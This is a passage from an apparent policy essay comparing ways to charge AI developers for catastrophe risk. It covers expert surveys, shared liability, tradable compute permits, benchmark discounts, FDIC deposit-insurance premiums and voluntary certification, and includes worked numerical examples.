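|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

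Both experts do best by telling the truth. (A separate payment for accurate predictions gives them a reason to predict honestly as well.)

The reward has to outweigh any other interest in the result. At $100,000 per point, the expert who has seen evidence gains about $30,000 by being honest, but a developer that could cut its fee by $10 million would still lie. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. A developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has no reason to understate the risk, unless the developers collude, but it does have a reason to exaggerate, since a higher fee hurts its rivals. Trout's main protection against such bias is to have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban respondents from polling one another just before the survey.

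The method's main weakness is that it rewards experts for answering honestly, whether or not they are right. If most of them share the same mistaken view of a danger, the fee can be wrong even when they all answer honestly.

### Shares of the industry's liability

Under Friedman's plan, the leading developers cover whatever the developer responsible for a catastrophe cannot pay. Nobody pays until a catastrophe happens, so the plan needs no estimate of its probability. The formula for each developer's share uses compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products, but Friedman does not say how much weight each should get. A shorter version of the argument, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), mentions only compute and revenue.

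The simplest formula would average a developer's shares of the three quantities. Suppose a catastrophe costs $2 trillion and the developer responsible can pay $500 billion. One of the remaining developers has 50% of that group's compute, 40% of its parameters and 30% of its revenue. These shares average 40%, so that developer would pay $600 billion of the outstanding $1.5 trillion.

If this developer had halved its model's parameters and doubled its training text, it would have used about the same compute, and the smaller model might have been just as dangerous. But the developer's share of the parameters would have been 25%, and its bill would have been $525 billion.

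All three inputs measure size, so a developer cannot reduce its share by taking more care, even though Friedman intends safer companies to pay less. The pressure to be careful would have to come from other developers. A developer that might owe $600 billion for a rival's mistake has good reason to find out how the rival protects its models, and to share any safety technique it discovers. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety standards and outside audits, and perhaps to set up a mutual insurance fund with higher contributions from riskier members. Those contributions would amount to a private catastrophe charge, set by companies that understand the technology and have their own money at stake.

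Sharing the cost could also make the responsible developer less careful. Friedman's usual remedy is to make that developer spend everything it has before the others pay anything. The plan reduces the judgment-proof problem but does not remove it, because the others might not have $1.5 trillion between them, particularly if the catastrophe had also damaged their businesses.

### Permits with a risk multiplier

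A charge fixes the price of training and lets developers decide how much to do. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would instead fix the total amount and let a market set the price. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, which would be lower for one with stronger safeguards and less risk of misuse. The number of permits a developer needs is then

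permits = training compute × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations at a multiplier of 1 and trades for $1 million. A developer with a multiplier of 2 needs 200 permits, which cost $200 million, for a training run of 10^26 operations. If better security and safeguards lower the multiplier to 1, the developer saves $100 million, whereas the same improvements would not reduce a charge based on compute alone.

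The cap limits how much this helps everyone else. In the example, the developer no longer needs 100 of its permits and can sell them to a rival, which can then do more training. If the multipliers measure danger correctly, the total danger does not change. Under a charge with the same multiplier, it could fall. A regulator could achieve this with permits by lowering the cap, as European regulators did in their carbon market after they had issued too many permits and the price had crashed. Christoph reports that the emissions the scheme covers have fallen by about 47% since 2005. An AI regulator would have to lower the cap every year just to keep up with better algorithms.

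Christoph prefers compute partly because judging what models can do is subjective. The multiplier brings back much of that judgement, which is the design's main weakness. A developer could save $100 million by persuading an evaluator to choose a multiplier of 1 instead of 2. Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run.

Permits could apply to the chips themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of computing equipment and robots, auction tradable permits, and pay the revenue out to citizens. A company would have to pay before building anything, so it would have fewer opportunities to evade the charge. But the charge would be the same whether the company used the chips to train a dangerous model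 or to forecast the weather.

### Discounts for good results

Faivre and Cen suggest taxing companies less if their systems do well on specified benchmarks, such as safety benchmarks. They think this would make a broad tax, such as one on profits, more precise. The state only has to define a good result and decide how much to cut the tax for it, rather than put a price on every point of a dangerous-capability score.

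A developer might train its model just to pass a safety benchmark, whereas a charge on dangerous capabilities gives it a reason to score badly by hiding what the model can do. Suppose a developer owes $400 million and passing would reduce this by 40%, or $160 million. Making the model reliably refuse to help with weapons would cost $200 million, while training it to refuse requests that closely resemble the test questions would cost $20 million. The developer would choose the cheaper method and save $140 million overall. Faivre and Cen recommend updating the benchmarks and watching for attempts to game them. Keeping the questions secret would also help.

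The value of a discount depends on the tax it reduces. An unprofitable developer owes no profits tax, so it would gain nothing by passing, however dangerous its model was. If the tax were based on training compute, the same 40% discount would be worth more to developers with larger training runs. That would be appropriate if larger runs were more dangerous, but the developer of a small but dangerous model would gain little.

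### How American banks pay for deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an American bank fails, and banks pay premiums for this protection. The FDIC says it calculates each premium by multiplying a base by a rate that depends on the bank's risk. Friedman cites the FDIC's formulas as a model for AI.

For almost 60 years, every bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how Congress ordered a change after a wave of bank failures. From 1993, the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital, which absorbs losses, and by the ratings that government examiners gave them. It wanted to use both measures because examiners knew more about a bank than its published accounts showed, while the capital ratio was objective and gave a weak bank a clear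 way to reduce its premium.

The groups predicted failure well, but the rates barely reflected the difference in risk. The safest group paid 23 cents a year per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents, about a third more. In data from 1985 to 2000, banks that belonged in the riskiest group were 37 times as likely to fail within five years as those in the safest. The FDIC later widened the range, and by 2007 rates ran from 5 to 43 cents. Rates still varied far less than risk did, because the FDIC feared that charging the weakest banks in full would push them into failure. A catastrophe charge could do the same to a start-up that had a dangerous model and little money.

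For about ten years, more than 95% of banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, because the FDIC's fund had reached its target and Congress did not allow the agency to keep charging healthy banks. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks had insurance for $262 billion of deposits without ever having paid a premium. A catastrophe charge could stop tracking risk in the same way if the law tied its rates to how much money the state needed.

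The FDIC's choice of base also let a bank lower its premium without lowering the FDIC's potential loss. Until 2011, the FDIC charged for domestic deposits, but banks can also fund themselves with secured loans, which the lender can recover first if the bank fails. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of insured deposits and pays 12 cents per $100, or $12 million a year. If it fails with $8 billion of assets left, the FDIC loses $2 billion. If the bank first replaces $4 billion of the deposits with secured loans, its premium falls to $7.2 million. But when it fails, the lenders take the first $4 billion, which leaves $4 billion to repay $6 billion of deposits, so the FDIC still loses $2 billion.

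In 2009, the FDIC raised its rate by up to half for banks with a lot of secured borrowing. Two years later, on instructions from Congress, it widened the base to cover banks' liabilities more generally, so banks could no longer shrink the base by replacing deposits with secured loans. If a state charged only for pre-training and developers switched to reinforcement learning, it could likewise raise the multiplier for developers that relied on reinforcement learning, or count that compute in the base. Widening the base is simpler when the state can measure what it has left out.

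The evidence on how banks respond to premiums is thinner. In the mid-1990s, the FDIC ran separate funds for banks and savings institutions, and rates fell in the bank fund first. Garnett and colleagues note that this gave institutions an incentive to move deposits to the cheaper fund. Congress took the risk seriously enough to order a one-time charge that refilled the savings fund so that its rates could fall too. The failure rates show that the FDIC could tell risky banks from safe ones, but not that higher premiums made any bank more careful.

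The FDIC also left the money that banks set aside for bad loans out of its premium formula, because a bank could have reduced its premium by setting aside less. A catastrophe charge should probably not rise with the number of safety incidents that a developer reports, because the developer could reduce its charge by reporting fewer.

The largest difference between deposit insurance and an AI charge is the data available. Since 2016, the FDIC has set small banks' rates with a statistical model of the chance of failure within three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016). It could build this model because hundreds of banks had failed. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate a developer's multiplier this way. In 2006, after several years with very few failures, the FDIC designed an earlier formula to predict downgrades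 by examiners instead. The equivalent for AI would be a formula that predicts near misses, but it would be useful only if developers disclosed them.

Established community banks now pay between 5 and 32 cents per $100 of the base, according to the Kansas City Fed, and in June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting these rates by 2 cents. The proposal would also give large banks a discount of up to 1 cent if they prepared for their own failure, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. This resembles a benchmark discount, but a bank would earn it through specific preparations instead of a test score. An AI charge could include a similar discount for security measures that an inspector can check.

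### One bill, three developers

An invented example shows how much the choice of base matters. The state wants to raise $1.5 billion a year from three developers, charging each in proportion to its share of the chosen base.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Efficiency of its methods | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Capability weight from tests | 3 | 1 | 3 |
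| Tokens a year | 50 trillion | 950 trillion | None metered |

Developer A has a very capable model with few customers, and developer B has a weaker model that hundreds of millions of people use. Developer C trains a model as capable as A's with a tenth of the compute, then publishes the weights, so nobody can count the tokens the model processes.

This example uses two possibilities for the expected harm, which the state cannot observe. If harm depends mostly on capability, A and C each cause $600 million and B causes $300 million. If it depends mostly on use, A and C each cause $100 million and B causes $1,300 million. In the table below, the misplaced amount is the total that some developers pay above their expected harm, which equals the total that others pay below it. The table is in millions of dollars, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

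| Base | A pays | B pays | C pays | Misplaced if harm follows capability | Misplaced if harm follows use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,154 | 231 | 115 | 554 | 1,069 |
| Effective compute | 682 | 136 | 682 | 164 | 1,164 |
| Capability | 643 | 214 | 643 | 86 | 1,086 |
| Capability, if tests give C a weight of 1 | 900 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 75 | 1,425 | 0 | 1,125 | 125 |
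| Compute × capability | 1,286 | 86 | 129 | 686 | 1,214 |
| Tokens × capability | 205 | 1,295 | 0 | 995 | 105 |
| Half on capability, half on tokens | 359 | 820 | 321 | 520 | 480 |
| Equal payments | 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 800 |

If harm follows capability, a charge on training compute takes far too much from A and only $115 million from C. Even equal payments would match the harm more closely. Correcting compute for efficiency removes most of the mismatch, but only because the state in this example knows that C's methods are ten times as efficient. A charge on evaluated capability matches the harm best. It still does better than a charge on training compute when the tests miss most of what C's model can do, though C then pays half of what it should.

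Multiplying compute by capability is worse than using either alone. A causes twice as much harm as B, but it has three times B's capability weight and five times B's compute, so the product makes A's charge 15 times B's. This counts much of the same difference twice, because A's model is more capable than B's largely as a result of the extra compute. The product also keeps the main error of charging by compute, which is treating C as a small developer.

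The state could remove the double counting by charging in proportion to the square root of the product. The misplaced amount would fall from $686 million to $353 million, but this is still about four times as much as with capability alone, because the formula combines a good proxy with a poor one.

Multiplying bases makes sense when they measure separate parts of the risk, such as the number of attempts at misuse and the chance that each succeeds. If harm follows use, tokens × capability misallocates $105 million, slightly less than tokens alone would. But a zero in any factor makes the whole charge zero, so C pays nothing under either base.

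*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety requirements based on a model's effective compute, scaled by its autonomy and reach. Both factors run from 0 to 1, relative to the rest of the industry. The proposal sets a minimum reach factor for highly capable models, so that a powerful model does not count as harmless just because it runs in isolation. A charge would need a similar minimum for open-weight models. Reach measures something that compute does not, but autonomy probably overlaps with compute, since larger training runs tend to produce models that can do more on their own.

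If harm follows use, tokens are by far the best single base. A charge on capability would collect $643 million from A, which causes only $100 million of harm, and $214 million from B, which causes $1,300 million. If the state doesn't know whether harm follows use or capability, it could raise half the money from tokens and half from capability. This would misplace about $500 million in either case, while choosing only one base would risk misplacing more than $1 billion. Adding two charges is therefore a better hedge than multiplying two proxies.

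The assumed harm largely determines which base comes out best in the example, so the example cannot show which is best in reality. It also tests only who pays, not how each developer would change its behavior. Suppose the state guessed the harm correctly and sent the developers fixed bills for $600 million, $300 million and $600 million. The misplaced amount would be zero, but no developer could reduce its bill by becoming safer, so the charge would prevent no harm.

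Collecting a fixed total also weakens the incentives. If A cut its training compute by 10% and the rate stayed at $2.31 per 10^18 operations, it would save $115 million. If the state still had to collect $1,500 million, it would raise the rate, and A would save only $29 million while B and C paid more. Friedman's plan has this feature too, because the developers' shares always add up to the whole loss.

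### A default rate that developers can lower

The state could also charge every developer on its training compute by default, but let a developer whose model passed independent tests pay according to the model's measured danger instead. The state would not have to test every model, and developers would have a reason to ask for a test.

*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2022) studies a similar scheme for pollution. A company can disclose its emissions, have an outsider verify them and pay tax on that amount. Otherwise, it pays tax on its output, at a rate based on the average emissions of the companies that have not disclosed. The cleanest companies disclose first because the average rate would tax them for more than they emit. This raises the average for the rest, so the next cleanest have a reason to disclose too.

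The example of the three developers shows how this could work for AI if harm follows capability. Suppose the tests are free and accurate, and the state knows that the total expected harm is $1,500 million. After each certification, the state divides the remaining expected harm by the remaining compute to get a new default rate.

| Who has certified | Default rate per 10^18 operations | A pays | B pays | C pays |
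|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2.31 | $1,154 million | $231 million | $115 million |
| A | $6 | $600 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| A and B | $12 | $600 million | $300 million | $600 million |

At first only A has a reason to take the test. Once A has certified, the default rate rises, and B can halve its bill by certifying too. C never takes the test, but it ends up paying the right amount because it is the only developer still on the default rate.

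The result depends on the state knowing the total harm. A government can sometimes estimate the total pollution in a region without knowing who emitted it, but nobody can measure the total risk from AI. If the state left the default rate at $2.31, A would certify and B and C would not. Revenue would fall to $946 million, and C would still pay only $115 million. Developers with the most dangerous models for their compute have the least reason to volunteer for certification. The state would have to set a high default rate by judgement, which might overcharge harmless developers that could not afford a test. A minimum size for the charge would protect the smallest of them but might also exempt a small, dangerous model.

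The cost of tests can also stop the process early. If certification cost B $350 million, B would stay on the default rate, because certifying would save it only $300 million. B would keep paying twice its expected harm, and C would keep paying half of its own. The state could pay for the tests, which would be worthwhile if they cost less than the harm they helped prevent.

An error in one developer's test changes what the others owe. Suppose A's test puts its expected harm at $300 million instead of the correct $600 million. The state would attribute the missing $300 million to the untested developers, and after B had certified, C would owe $900 million. C would then certify and pay $600 million, leaving the total $300 million too low. A developer that could influence its own test would therefore push costs first onto its competitors and then onto the public.

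*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification with a different reward. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would also encourage developers to accept inspection. But removing liability leaves more harm for a catastrophe charge to cover, so the two rewards would partly conflict. If all of the risk in the original example came from customers' misuse, and certification removed the $500 million of expected liability without changing the risk, the right charge would rise from $15.5 billion to $16 billion. A lower charge would be justified only if certification had made the developer safer.
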